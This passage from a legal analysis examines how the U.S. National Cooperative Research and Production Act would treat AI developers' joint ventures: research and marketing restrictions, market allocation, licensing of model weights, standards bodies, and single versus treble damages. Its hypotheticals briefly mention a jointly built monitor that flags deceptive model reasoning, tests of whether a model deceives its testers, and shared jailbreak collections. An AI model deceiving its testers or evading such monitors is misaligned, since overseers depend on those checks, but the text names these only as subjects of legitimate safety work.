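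The opening words of paragraph (8), "except as provided in paragraphs (2), (3), and (6)", are more important. Members may be able to prove that their venture will fail unless everybody gives up parallel research. That would satisfy the test in paragraph (8), but parallel research falls under paragraph (3), where the only justification is preventing misappropriation. The opening words also stop paragraph (8) from excluding a clause that is allowed under paragraph (3).

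Congress did not say what happens when a clause falls under both paragraphs (3) and (6). Kobak described a dispute that illustrates the problem, although it arose under European law. An American company had contributed a secret chemical process to a joint venture with a Spanish partner. When the American company sold its share after seventeen years, the partner could keep using the process at the existing plant but had to negotiate new terms to use it elsewhere. Nine years later, the partner announced a larger plant that would use the process, without having agreed terms. Had the Act applied, the limit would have had a strong case for the exception in paragraph (3), because it protected a contributed secret. But it also restricted production at another plant, and paragraph (6) has no exception for protecting secrets. A court could treat the limit as an ordinary licence restriction, though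 the wording of paragraph (6) does not guarantee that.

### Common clauses in a research agreement

Suppose three AI developers start a venture to build a monitor, a program that reads another model's reasoning and flags signs of deception. Each contributes secret training data, and one already owns patents on a similar tool that works fairly well. The table shows how the Act would probably treat the clauses their lawyers might propose.

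| Clause | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep each other's training data secret | Protected | The rule directly prevents misappropriation of contributed information |
| Engineers who have seen a partner's data stay off rival monitors for six months | Protected | It restricts other research, but only while those engineers could still use the secrets |
| Sales staff stay out of the project's technical meetings | Protected | If any paragraph covers this, it is (8), and the venture can show a need for it |
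| No member may use the venture's unpublished results in rival research | Protected in most cases | Paragraph (3) lets members guard results against misappropriation. The excuse ends once the venture publishes them |
| Members license their existing patents to each other for the joint work | Probably protected | The licence is part of what each member contributes |
| Members license their existing patents for each other's commercial products | Excluded by (3) | A duty to license does not prevent misappropriation |
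| No member may join another venture that is building a monitor | Excluded by (3) in most cases | A secrecy rule would usually protect the information just as well |
| No member may develop its own monitor for two years | Excluded by (3) | Competition from a partner is not misappropriation |
| Every member must build the monitor into its commercial models | Excluded by (6) | It requires something of members' own production, and no reason excuses that |

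The lack of protection would probably matter most to the developers for the two-year ban. Each may fear that the others will save their best ideas for their own projects. This fear is sensible, but a company that withholds its own ideas takes nothing from its partners. The developers could narrow the ban to people who have handled a partner's secrets, as in the six-month rule, or keep it as it is and defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

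The Federal Circuit's *Princo Corporation v. ITC* (2010) is encouraging for companies that defend such a ban. Philips and Sony worked together on recordable compact discs in the 1980s and had two ways of encoding position information on a disc. They chose Philips's method for their technical standard and licensed the patents on both methods as a package. Princo, a disc maker accused of infringing Philips's patents, argued that the partners had secretly agreed not to license Sony's method to anyone who wanted to make a rival kind of disc. According to the FTC, a divided panel of the court had earlier sided with Princo because the restrictions blocked the development of alternative technologies.

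The full court ruled for Philips. Princo was using the alleged agreement as a defence to a patent claim, and the court held, without deciding whether the agreement existed, that it would not have been a misuse of the patents Philips was enforcing. The court also considered antitrust principles. It said that courts judge partners' promises not to compete with their own venture under the rule of reason, and it quoted a leading treatise that takes the same view of promises not to innovate in the venture's field. *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, a newsletter from the law firm Finnegan, describes the court as seeing a legitimate exchange of assurances that neither partner would exploit the other's investment. The dissenting judges agreed that the rule of reason applied but wanted a shorter version of it, in which a court presumes harm from any agreement not to compete.

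Princo also failed to show a "reasonable probability" that Sony's method would have become a competitive force. The evidence indicated that the method was unreliable and prone to errors. The three AI developers would be in a weaker position, because one of them already has a tool that works. A customer could argue that the ban kept a real alternative off the market and, if that argument succeeded, could recover triple damages.

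Part (A) of paragraph (3) covers only inventions that did not come from the venture, so the origin of a technology also matters under the Act. Princo argued that Sony had developed its method alone, but the Federal Circuit accepted findings that the method came out of the joint work. Part (A) would therefore cover a promise to withhold an invention Sony had brought to the venture, but not a promise to withhold a jointly developed method.

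The duty to license existing patents is harder to classify than the table suggests. Read literally, part (A) always excludes this duty, because the duty covers something the venture did not develop. That would be odd in a statute meant to encourage joint research. Kobak points out that several companies often own different pieces of one technology, so none can proceed without the others' permission. The wording of paragraph (3) supports a narrower reading of part (A) for licences used in the joint work itself. It protects information "contributed by" members, so Congress must have expected members to promise contributions. That argument is hard to extend to licences for each member's own products. The developers can still sign such licences, which ordinary antitrust law usually favours because they let more companies use an invention.

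Paragraph (3) can also exclude a secrecy clause that stops a company from disclosing its own information. In *Berkey*, Kodak made Sylvania keep Sylvania's own new flash secret from other camera makers. A promise not to reveal Kodak's camera designs would have prevented misappropriation, but Sylvania could not misappropriate its own invention. Similarly, the AI developers can forbid each other to publish a partner's data, but paragraph (3) excludes a clause that forbids a member to publish weaknesses it found by itself in its own model.

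### Is an AI model researched or produced?

Several of these answers depend on whether training an AI model, or running it for customers, is research or production. Congress did not define production. The Act's list of purposes includes "experimental production and testing of models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes" and, as a separate item, the "production of a product, process, or service". The word "models" does not settle the question, since Congress passed the original Act in 1984 and almost certainly was not thinking of today's AI systems.

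There is a good case that training a model is research. Developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and they never release many of the models they train. The result of a training run is a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Weights look more like information than like a manufactured article, and Wright, citing the conference report, describes the basic products of research as knowledge and information. Similarly, most people would say that programmers develop a program, and would use "production" only for making copies of it.

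However, a company that spends months training a model with a method it has already tested, in order to sell access to the result, is making the product it sells. The conference report declines to protect ventures that only prepare a product for the market, which suggests that technical work can stop being research when its aim is commercial. Running a finished model in a laboratory to see whether it deceives its testers is an experiment, but running it for paying customers is even more clearly production than training it, because each answer is part of a service the company sells.

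A court would therefore do best to classify each activity by its purpose. Small trial runs and safety tests would be research, a full run to train a model for release would be production of a product, and answering customers' requests would be production of a service. Some cases would still be mixed, because a company may begin a run as an experiment and sell the model if it turns out well. Kobak urged enforcers to judge agreements by what the parties knew when they signed rather than by what happened later. For training runs, the best evidence would be budgets and launch plans from that time.

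Whether training counts as research or production makes little difference to a pause term or any other limit on training that members adopt for safety. Paragraph (3) excludes limits on research unless they prevent misappropriation, and paragraph (6) excludes limits on production without exception. The classification matters much more for a clause that protects secrets, such as a rule that no member may train a commercial model on a partner's contributed data. The rule would keep the Act's protection under paragraph (3) but lose it under a literal reading of paragraph (6). A court could avoid that result by treating the rule as a limit on a licence, as with the chemical process.

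Companies that train a model together also need to know whether the training is production before they notify the venture. The Justice Department tells ventures to state clearly if production is one of their purposes, and to give the nationality of every member and of whoever controls it. The limit on damages then covers production only if the main facilities are in the United States or its territories. Any foreign company that is a member or controls one must also come from a country whose law treats Americans no worse than its own nationals in such ventures. The 1993 House report counted treaties as part of that law, and the department says most countries qualify, so the location of the facilities could be the bigger obstacle. If training is production, developers that trained a commercial model together mainly in a Norwegian data centre would keep the rule of reason for the joint training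 but could owe triple damages over it. Developers that are unsure whether training is production can supply the extra details anyway, but that does not satisfy the location requirement.

Paragraph (7) should be less of a problem for them. They could train a new model in data centres they already own, because the exception for new products would almost certainly apply. The exception would probably not apply if they combined those data centres to run models they each already sell.

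## Restrictions on marketing and the division of markets

Paragraphs (2) and (4) of section 4301(b) leave unprotected most agreements about who may sell the results of a joint project, to whom and on what terms. Paragraph (2) excludes agreements about members' marketing, even of a product they developed together, but has an exception for licensing the venture's intellectual property. Paragraph (4) excludes any division of a market between competitors, without exception. AI companies can fairly easily avoid paragraph (4) if they divide only research. It is much harder to say which ways of offering an AI model count as licensing under paragraph (2).

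### How far paragraph (2) reaches

Paragraph (2) excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a member's marketing, distribution or provision of a product, process or service. A promise not to sell in Canada restricts marketing. A promise to give every customer a free safety filter requires a member to provide something, so it falls outside the Act even though it benefits customers. A shared sales team involves marketing even if each member can still sell on its own.

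The 1984 version used the words "production or marketing". When Congress moved production to a separate paragraph in 1993, it added "distribution" and "provision". The word "provision" matters for AI because it includes services offered free of charge, as models often are. An agreed release date therefore falls under paragraph (2) whether or not the members charge for their models.

The words "any product" include products that the venture itself developed. Paragraph (6), on production, makes an exception for production by the venture, but paragraph (2) makes no such general exception for marketing the venture's output. Its narrow exceptions for some of that output would be pointless if marketing all of it were already protected. Two carmakers that build a battery plant together can therefore keep the Act's protection for making the batteries, but not for an agreement on how to sell them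 to other carmakers. This limit is sensible because companies that share a factory have much the same production costs, so most of the remaining competition between them is in selling.

Members probably cannot avoid paragraph (2) by setting up a separate company to do the selling, even though the paragraph covers only marketing by a "party to such venture". If the members agree to leave all sales to the new company, they have restricted their own marketing. Even if they stay free to sell, a court could treat the company as a party to the venture or as the members' agent.

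The words "otherwise involving" are the hardest to apply, because nearly all commercial research involves marketing in the sense that somebody hopes to sell the result. A court would probably ask whether a clause directly concerns how members offer products to customers. If the members of a testing venture agree on how to calculate a safety score, they are agreeing on a research method, which should stay protected. If they also agree not to advertise their scores, paragraph (2) excludes that promise. They may have a good reason for it, since small differences in a score can mislead customers, but they would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

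### The exceptions for members and for older ventures

Exception (A) allows members to distribute among themselves what the venture produces. The two carmakers can agree that one takes 60 per cent of the batteries and the other 40 per cent. They lose protection if they also agree that neither will resell its share, because that promise concerns sales to outsiders.

For AI companies, exception (A) covers a joint model that the venture runs on its own computers for its members' use. The exception is limited to things "produced by" the venture, so it might not apply if a court treats training a model as research rather than production. The members could then rely on exception (C), which covers intellectual property "developed through" the venture.

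Exception (B) lets a venture market proprietary information it developed, such as patents and trade secrets, but only if the venture was formed under a written agreement from before 10 June 1993. The information can be newer than the agreement, so a consortium formed in 1990 could in principle use this exception for software it wrote in 2026, though few AI ventures are that old.

Exception (B) still helps in interpreting exception (C), which covers ventures formed since. In exception (C), the U.S. Congress replaced "marketing" with "licensing, conveying, or transferring". Marketing technology could include advertising it or hiring a common sales agent, while licensing it means giving somebody permission to use it, and conveying or transferring it means handing over the rights. Courts usually assume that a change of wording within one provision is deliberate, so exception (C) is probably narrower.

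### What the licensing exception covers for AI

Exception (C) protects the "licensing, conveying, or transferring of intellectual property" developed through the venture. This exception fits the definition of a joint venture, which lets members grant licences for their results. An agreement on who may license a joint patent, and for what royalty, should therefore fall within the Act, but an agreement on what licensees charge for their own products should not, because it concerns the marketing of those products.

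Model weights fit the exception well while they are secret. The statute lists trade secrets as an example of intellectual property, so a venture could license its weights to a hospital group that promises to keep them confidential. Publishing weights for anyone to download is a harder case, because publication ends the secret instead of transferring it, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If no other right covers them, there may be no intellectual property to license, and publication would be distribution of a product. But a free model seldom harms customers, so the venture's members would rarely need the protection.

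Copyright clearly protects the code of software that tests a model. A licence that lets an outside testing firm adapt that code should qualify for the exception. But companies also sell finished software under licences. If every such licence counted, software companies could jointly plan their sales to customers and keep the Act's protection, while carmakers could not. A court could avoid that result by distinguishing permission to use a technology from the sale of a finished program, but it would have to base the distinction on the Act's purpose, because the exception does not contain it.

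It can be unclear whether a dataset was "developed through" a venture. A secret collection of jailbreaks can be a trade secret, and copyright may protect the way its makers selected and arranged it. But if members brought 30,000 of its 50,000 prompts from their own files and the venture wrote the other 20,000, only those 20,000 clearly qualify. Members could argue that the sorted and labelled collection is new as a whole, which is plausible if the sorting took real work. The same problem arises when a venture retrains a member's existing model, since the original weights came from that member.

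Paid access to a hosted model is the most commercially valuable case and the weakest candidate for the exception. The customer sends prompts to the company's computers and gets answers back, but doesn't receive the weights. The terms of use may contain a licence, but the customer is mainly paying for work that the model does, which fits very well within the "provision" of a service that paragraph (2) expressly covers. If a few words in the terms of use were enough to turn hosted access into licensing, the exception would cover agreements between AI companies on almost any aspect of their sales.

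The result may differ when another company does the hosting. If a venture licenses its weights to a cloud company that is not a member, the licence can qualify, and paragraph (2) does not cover the cloud company's own decisions about its customers. This changes if the cloud company is a member, because an agreement about the access it sells is then an agreement about a member's services.

No authority settles these points. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, searched for cases that applied the Act or its 1984 predecessor and found none, though a handful mentioned it. In one, a federal appeals court noted that the Open Software Foundation had registered under the Act, but said this had no direct importance for the issues before it. Dougherty thought lawyers avoided the Act because courts had not tested it, which in turn gave courts no chance to test it. Companies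 that want certainty about hosted access would do better to keep joint decisions about it out of their agreement.

### Market allocation

Competitors allocate a market when they agree not to compete for the same business. Felstead lists three common ways to divide a market, which are by geography, by type of customer and by category of product. One AI company might take Europe and leave North America to a rival, one might serve banks and the other hospitals, or one might sell coding tools and the other image generators.

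Paragraph (4) excludes any agreement or other conduct "allocating a market with a competitor". The 1984 version had no such paragraph. Most allocations would fall under paragraph (2) anyway because they restrict marketing. But paragraph (4) also applies to a deal with a competitor outside the venture, and it can cover purchases as well as sales, as when two labs agree on which of them will buy from each chip supplier. It has no exception for licences, so an agreement can satisfy the licensing exception in paragraph (2) and still lose protection under paragraph (4).

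Under ordinary antitrust law, the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972). Topco was a purchasing cooperative owned by about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains. It supplied them with more than 1,000 items, most under brands it owned, so that they could compete with the private labels of national chains. Each member had a licence to sell Topco brands in its own territory and could lose its membership for selling them elsewhere. On average, members had only about 6 per cent of the market in their areas, and Topco brands made up only a tenth of the goods they sold.

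A lower court upheld Topco's territories because they helped small chains compete with large ones. The Supreme Court reversed and applied the per se rule. It held that only Congress, not Topco or the courts, could choose to give up competition in one part of the economy to get more of it in another. It also struck down limits on selling to other retailers, because those limits controlled which customers a member could serve.

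Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent makes the best argument for the other side. No Topco products existed before the cooperative, so the members had not stopped competing over anything they already sold. The territories gave each chain a reason to promote the new brand locally, and Burger considered them reasonable ancillary restraints. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result because the per se rule was established, but he expected the decision to help the biggest chains get bigger.

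*Topco* is an awkward precedent for research ventures because it involved a genuine cooperative whose restrictions covered only its own brands. By 1985 a senior Justice Department official was telling lawyers that courts would no longer decide such a case the same way, but the Supreme Court relied on *Topco* again in 1990.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer et al. v. BRG of Georgia, Inc., et al* (1990) concerned courses for people preparing for the Georgia bar examination. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, the largest national provider, had competed intensely in Georgia for about three years. In 1980 Harcourt gave BRG an exclusive licence to use its materials and trade name in Georgia. Harcourt promised not to compete with BRG there, and BRG promised not to compete with Harcourt elsewhere. Harcourt received $100 for each student and 40 per cent of revenue above $350. The price of the course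 then rose from $150 to more than $400.

The lower courts had ruled for the companies, partly because they thought an illegal allocation had to divide a market in which both sides had already competed. The Supreme Court disagreed and held the agreement unlawful on its face. It noted that the members of Topco had never competed in the same market, and said such agreements are unlawful whether companies split a market they share or reserve separate markets for each other. The rule therefore covers potential competitors, so an AI company that has never sold to consumers would risk antitrust liability by promising a rival that it will stay out of the consumer market.

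Courts have been more lenient when a division of markets supports a genuine joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers had built a shared building for their stores and agreed that one would sell appliances and furniture there and the other would sell building materials and tools. A federal appeals court treated the agreement as an ancillary restraint, because a retailer might not have joined the project if its partner could sell the same goods next door. Felstead quotes the judge's view that "the Rule of Reason is the norm" when cooperation makes the partners more productive. A lab could use *Polk* to defend a narrow division tied to a joint product, but not to regain the Act's protection.

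### Dividing research and dividing customers

Suppose two AI labs want to know whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A good set of biological tests costs $6 million to build, and a good set of cyber tests costs $4 million. Working alone, each lab would spend $10 million, for a total of $20 million. They agree that the first lab will build the biological tests, the second will build the cyber tests, and both will receive all the tests and results. This reduces the total cost to $10 million.

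This agreement does not allocate a market, because each lab can still sell any model to any customer. Joint research requires some division of work. If assigning tasks counted as allocating a market, the Act would protect very few of the ventures that Congress meant to encourage.

Suppose the same two labs agree that the first will serve only businesses and the second only consumers. They would be dividing the market by customer, which has nothing to do with building tests. Paragraphs (2) and (4) both exclude this agreement, a court would very likely hold it illegal per se, and the Justice Department could prosecute it as a crime. If a business with 10,000 employees pays $30 a month for each of them, when competition would have kept the price at $25, it overpays by $600,000 a year and could sue for three times that amount.

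After *Topco*, a court is unlikely to let competitors justify dividing customers by pointing to benefits elsewhere. The labs might reply that specialising makes their models safer, since one can concentrate on protecting company data and the other on protecting children. But each lab is free to specialise for that reason without a promise from its rival.

If the labs divide the research and also promise not to do any biological or cyber testing outside their assigned areas, paragraph (3) excludes the promise unless it is needed to prevent misappropriation. A customer could also argue that the labs had allocated a research market. A more ordinary risk arises if the labs sell testing to other companies. An agreement that only the first lab will offer biological tests to outside customers allocates a market for testing services, even though the lab does the same work for the venture.

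### Field-of-use licences

Patent owners have long granted field-of-use licences, which let the licensee use a technology only for stated purposes. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a licence that let a company make patented amplifiers for home use but not for cinemas. Such licences can also divide customers between competitors, which makes them the most difficult case under the Act.

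Suppose two labs develop a monitor that checks the answers of AI systems for dangerous errors, and their venture owns the technology. The table shows how paragraphs (2) and (4) would probably apply to different licences.

| Licence terms | Paragraph (2) | Paragraph (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs may use the monitor for safety testing only | Within the licensing exception | No allocation, because both have the same limit |
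| An outside medical software company may use it for medical products only | Within the licensing exception | No allocation in most cases, if both labs can still sell to hospitals |
| One lab alone may use it in medical products, and the other alone in financial products | Probably within the licensing exception | Doubtful |
| The same split, and neither lab may sell any other monitor in the other's field | Excluded | Excluded |

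The split between medical and financial products is a doubtful case, with good arguments on both sides. The labs could argue that they are licensing their own invention, which the Act's definition permits, and that each can still sell a different monitor in the other's field. They could add that neither would pay the high cost of adapting the monitor to hospitals or banks if the other could copy the result and sell it to the same customers.

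But *Topco* also involved licences that covered only the venture's own brands, and the agreement in *Palmer* was unlawful even though it included a licence from Harcourt. The labs' position is worse because they control the venture. In *United States v. Sealy* (1967), a mattress company had licensed its trademark to manufacturers for use in separate territories. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the territories as an agreement among the manufacturers, not as limits imposed by an independent licensor, because the manufacturers owned and ran Sealy. The case also involved price fixing, which makes it less useful against a licence that only limits fields of use.

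A court should probably treat exclusive fields for competing members as allocation under paragraph (4). The paragraph has no exception for licences, and customers in each field lose a seller that would otherwise have had the technology. Outside the Act, the labs would have a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason, following *Polk*, if they could show that exclusivity was necessary to get the monitor adapted. The labs could avoid most of the risk if both had rights in both fields and each kept the improvements it paid for.

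## How courts decide whether conduct falls inside the Act

A court decides whether a venture meets the Act's definition, and whether a clause of its agreement is excluded conduct, only if somebody sues. No official rules on these questions in advance, and judges have seldom had to. In the two best-documented cases, the defendants defeated the per se claims under ordinary antitrust law, and the judges did not decide what the Act means. The main sources on who must prove coverage, and when, are the statute and one Justice Department brief.

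### What a notification proves

When a venture files a notification, the Justice Department publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, naming the members and describing their plans in general terms. Staff check that the filing contains enough information for a notice and look for signs of an antitrust problem. But they publish the notice whether or not they open an inquiry, according to the department's staff guidance, which also asks members to submit a draft of the notice. Publication therefore does not mean that the department has approved the venture.

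The US Congress ruled out that argument in section 4305(g). A member may use the facts of filing and publication only to show that it qualifies for detrebling. Nothing the agencies do under the notification procedure is admissible to support or answer an antitrust claim. An AI lab therefore cannot defend itself by telling a jury that the department read its plan and published it without complaint, and a plaintiff cannot support its claim by showing that the staff sent back a first version for more detail.

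Section 4305(g) mentions only the agencies' actions, so a lab might try to rely on their silence, but a court would very likely treat that the same way as relying on their actions. Section 4305(f) also bars courts from reviewing what the agencies did, or failed to do, with a notification. Companies that want the department's opinion before they act have to use a separate procedure and request a business review letter.

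### Addamax v. Open Software Foundation

In May 1988 eight computer makers, including Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and IBM, formed the nonprofit Open Software Foundation to develop a version of the Unix operating system. They said they feared that AT&T, which had invented Unix, and Sun Microsystems would establish a single dominant version. The foundation registered under the 1984 Act. Its Federal Register notice listed research, but also the "production and marketing" of software and other proprietary information from the venture. The founders may have chosen that wording to fit the Act's exception for a venture's own proprietary information, but publication of the notice did not settle whether the wording fit.

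In November 1989 the foundation sought bids for a security program. Addamax bid and lost to a competitor, SecureWare. In 1991 Addamax sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, alleging that the founders were using the foundation as a buyers' cartel to force down the price of such programs. Addamax's president recalled a foundation negotiator telling him that the offer would not exceed six figures, far below what the program had cost to develop.

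In *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc* (1995), Judge Tauro mentioned the Act only in a footnote about the foundation's registration, although section 4302 looked like an obvious defence to Addamax's per se claims. He rejected those claims because joint buying often saves money and because the effects of standardisation on the computer industry were hard to gauge. He let the rule of reason claims continue, partly because an internal memo reported that the founders wanted a "hammer, axe or two-by-four" to beat the competition. The foundation's head of engineering had also testified that he knew of no research into new products.

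That testimony could have mattered under the Act too, because an organisation that only assembles and promotes bought components may not be doing research. Addamax made roughly this point when, according to Tech Monitor, it questioned the foundation's basis in the Act and called the foundation at best an advertising agency for products that others had mostly developed. Tauro used the evidence only to assess harm to competition. He had already rejected the per se claims, so he did not need to decide whether the foundation was a research venture.

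The parties then agreed to try causation and damages first, with the court assuming that the defendants had broken the law. After a 12-day trial, Tauro found that the alleged violations were not a material cause of Addamax's losses. The company's program was late, expensive and more complex than buyers needed. On appeal, Boudin (1998), in *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software*, upheld the result and gave the foundation's registration no weight. He reasoned that a genuine venture making a new product can benefit the economy, so courts should use the rule of reason to judge what it pays for its inputs. Section 4302 would have led to the same test.

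A venture with a real product may therefore gain little from section 4302 beyond what ordinary law already gives it. Detrebling never applied because Addamax recovered nothing, but the suit still took seven years. The foundation and Hewlett-Packard later argued that their insurer should have defended the suit, and they lost that case in an opinion by Judge Lipez.

### NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike

NSS Labs tested security software and sold reports comparing the products. It belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which has more software vendors than testers as members. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a voluntary standard under which testers give vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs refused to follow it because a vendor that knows the test can prepare its product to pass. That September NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging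 that vendors had agreed to boycott testers who ignored the standard.

AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the per se claims against it. Since 2004, section 4302 has protected a "standards development organization" from the per se rule while it develops standards. Symantec and ESET argued that the court should extend this protection to them as members, although the text does not do so. NSS Labs replied that AMTSO was not a true standards organisation. The Act's definition requires procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers.

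The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) then urged the court to treat section 4302 as an affirmative defence, which a defendant must raise and prove. The department argued that AMTSO knew its own procedures best and that courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It also said it was too early to decide, because on a motion to dismiss the court takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and does not weigh evidence. It added that even if NSS Labs had the burden of proof, its allegations about vendor control were enough at that stage. The department knew of no earlier decision on who had the burden.

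Judge Beth Labson Freeman's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, issued in August 2019 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, left open whether the Act applied, because the per se claims failed either way. Freeman thought the question might raise factual issues, and noted that the standard dealt with what testers and vendors must tell each other, not with how to test. The per se claims failed because the standard was voluntary and had a plausible justification, and because NSS Labs had not shown that the defendants dominated a market or cut off its access to one. The rule of reason claims also failed, partly because the complaint did not properly define the markets.

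Freeman allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. It did so in October, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm, and the defendants again moved to dismiss. In December, NSS Labs (2019) announced that it had dropped the suit without prejudice, so it could sue again later. AMTSO then sought its legal fees under a California law against suits meant to chill speech, not under the Act. AMTSO lost, according to Docket Navigator's *Antitrust Report* (2020), because it had invoked that law only in case its motion to dismiss failed.

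### Who has to prove coverage, and when

The department's brief concerned a standards body, but its main argument also fits joint ventures. Members know why they formed a venture and what they needed from each other, while a customer who sues them usually does not. Section 4305(g) also suggests that a defendant seeking detrebling must prove it is entitled to it, because the section admits the filing as evidence for "establishing" that a person is entitled to the limit on damages.

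A court would probably make the defendants prove that their conduct falls inside the Act, both for section 4302 and for detrebling. There is a respectable argument for putting the burden on the plaintiff under section 4302, which does not exempt anyone from liability and only determines which test the court applies. A plaintiff who wants the per se rule normally has to show that the conduct belongs in that narrow category, and also requiring the plaintiff to show that section 4302 does not apply would be a small step. The argument is much weaker for detrebling, which takes away two thirds of the damages a plaintiff would otherwise recover.

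The exclusions also raise the question of who must prove what. Suppose a customer proves that several labs told each other how much computing power they had used in past training runs. The labs answer that their safety tests reasonably required the figures. A court would probably expect the labs to prove this, because they designed the tests and the customer may never have seen them. A short note written before the exchange, explaining why the testers needed the figures, would be much better evidence than an explanation from the labs' lawyers three years later.

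A venture will rarely prove coverage on a motion to dismiss. The judge can consider the complaint, documents attached to it and some public records. Freeman, for example, read the AMTSO standard and accepted website evidence that ESET had voted against it. A Federal Register notice is also a public record, but it cannot prove what members did after they filed. A plaintiff may have an easier time, because if a complaint plausibly alleges that members of a testing venture agreed on the prices they charge customers, the judge can take that as true and hold that the Act does not protect the agreement.

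AMTSO's lawyers complained in Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that the department's approach would force standards bodies to prove at trial that they qualify. This slightly overstates the problem, because a judge can grant summary judgment before trial if the important facts are undisputed. But summary judgment usually comes after both sides have collected documents and testimony, which is expensive. In *Addamax*, it came four years after the complaint.

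Neither case clarifies the eight exclusions for joint ventures, which courts have hardly interpreted. Any view on what counts as licensing under paragraph (2), or as "reasonably required" under paragraph (1), is therefore mostly a prediction based on the text.

### Cooperation without a contract

Section 4302 guarantees rule-of-reason review only for making or performing a contract, but the Act's definition of a joint venture also covers activities without a contract. Informal cooperation can therefore be a joint venture under the Act and still not be guaranteed rule-of-reason review.

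Suppose safety researchers at two labs email each other whenever they discover a new jailbreak, but neither lab has promised to share anything. They are exchanging research information, which is one of the Act's listed purposes, but it is hard to say that they are performing a contract. Instead of a contract, a Sherman Act plaintiff can prove what Freeman, quoting an earlier case, called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" with an unlawful objective. The same emails could therefore help prove an agreement under the Sherman Act without amounting to a contract under section 4302.

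A defendant's strongest argument is often that it never agreed to anything, but to use section 4302 it has to show that it made a contract or was making one. It can argue both in the alternative, though a jury may find the combination unconvincing.

The contract can be oral for section 4302, but detrebling requires a written one, because the filing period runs from a written agreement. Members must also stay within the contract's scope. If two managers at a meeting about jailbreak tests start discussing when to launch their next models, they are no longer performing a contract to test for jailbreaks. Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, but the agreement may still count as a contract if members have at least promised to keep what they receive confidential. The lack of a contract should matter little for purely technical exchanges, because courts usually apply the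 rule of reason to them anyway.

### Putting AI testing rules in a standards body

AI labs could ask a standards body to write rules for testing models before release. This has some appeal, because Congress gave standards bodies a much shorter list of exclusions than it gave joint ventures, but the Act protects the body and not the companies that write the standard.

| | Joint venture members | Standards body | AI labs taking part in the body |
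|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of the rule of reason | Yes, when making or performing the contract | Yes, for standards work | No |
| Detrebling | Yes, for conduct within a notification | Yes, for conduct within a notification | No, if their business is likely to benefit directly |
| Excluded conduct | The eight paragraphs of section 4301(b) | Exchanging commercial information without reasonable need, allocating markets, and setting or restraining prices | Ordinary antitrust law applies |

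Section 4301(c), which lists excluded conduct for standards bodies, does not mention restrictions on marketing, production or research. A voluntary standard advising developers to pass certain tests before release could therefore stay within the Act, although the same advice from a joint venture might fall under paragraph (2) of the list for joint ventures.

Under section 4303(e), a participant remains exposed to treble damages if it works directly on a standard, is not a full-time employee of the standards body, and is in a line of business likely to benefit directly from the work. A lab that sends an engineer to the drafting committee would usually meet all three conditions. If a customer proved a loss of $2 million, a notified standards body would owe that amount plus interest and costs, but the lab could owe $6 million. A university professor on the same committee might not meet the third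 condition. However, section 4303 refers to claims against the organisation, so it is unclear whether the professor's liability would be limited to single damages.

The body also has to qualify, and balance could be difficult to achieve in an industry with a few large developers. The Justice Department pointed out in its brief that requiring 70 per cent of votes does not guarantee consensus if one group holds most of them. The Act defines a standards body by reference to a 1998 government circular, which did not explain what balance means. A 2016 revision calls for "meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties", with no single interest dominating. If developers held seven of ten votes on a testing standard, they would have much the same problem as AMTSO's vendors. Giving independent testers, business customers and academics real votes would help.

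MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025) reports that the Justice Department and the patent office told a court that concerns about such harm are especially acute when large implementers with market power control these organizations. Implementers are companies that use a standard in their products, as the leading AI labs would.

Plaintiffs must still plead specific facts. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015), the inventor of a table-saw safety device alleged that manufacturers had boycotted the device and corrupted a safety standard to keep it off the market. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim about the standard because the complaint did not plausibly allege a conspiracy to manipulate it.

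The labs could get more from the Act by splitting the work. They could develop and check the test methods in a notified joint venture, then give the results to a balanced standards body. The venture would make them eligible for the Act's single-damages limit on the research. They would still risk triple damages for their part in writing the standard and for any separate promise to each other not to release models that fail the tests.

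## How single damages work and when triple damages return

The limit to single damages in section 4303 is probably the Act's most valuable protection, because a venture with a genuine project would usually be judged under the rule of reason anyway. Members can easily lose this limit by filing a few days late or forgetting to report that a company has joined. It probably does not apply when the United States government sues as a customer.

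### Private, state and state-law claims

The current U.S. Code applies the limit separately to three kinds of claim. Subsection (a) covers private suits under section 4 of the Clayton Act. It also covers a state's suit over its own purchases, because the Supreme Court held in 1942 that a state is a "person" who can sue under the triple-damages provision.

Subsection (b) covers parens patriae suits under section 4C of the Clayton Act. In these suits, a state can represent only residents who are natural persons, so an attorney general cannot use one to recover a local company's losses. The state recovers the residents' total damage instead of three times that amount.

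Subsection (c) covers damages under state antitrust laws, including suits by indirect purchasers where a state allows them. Under (a) and (b) the plaintiff "shall recover" actual damages and interest, but under (c) the plaintiff "shall not recover in excess of" them. Subsection (c) therefore sets only a ceiling, and a plaintiff whose state gives less gets the smaller amount. Because it limits only damages, its effect on the civil penalties that some states impose is unclear.

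All three subsections have the same two conditions. The claim must result from conduct within the scope of the notification, and the plaintiff must have filed it after the notification took effect.

### Interest

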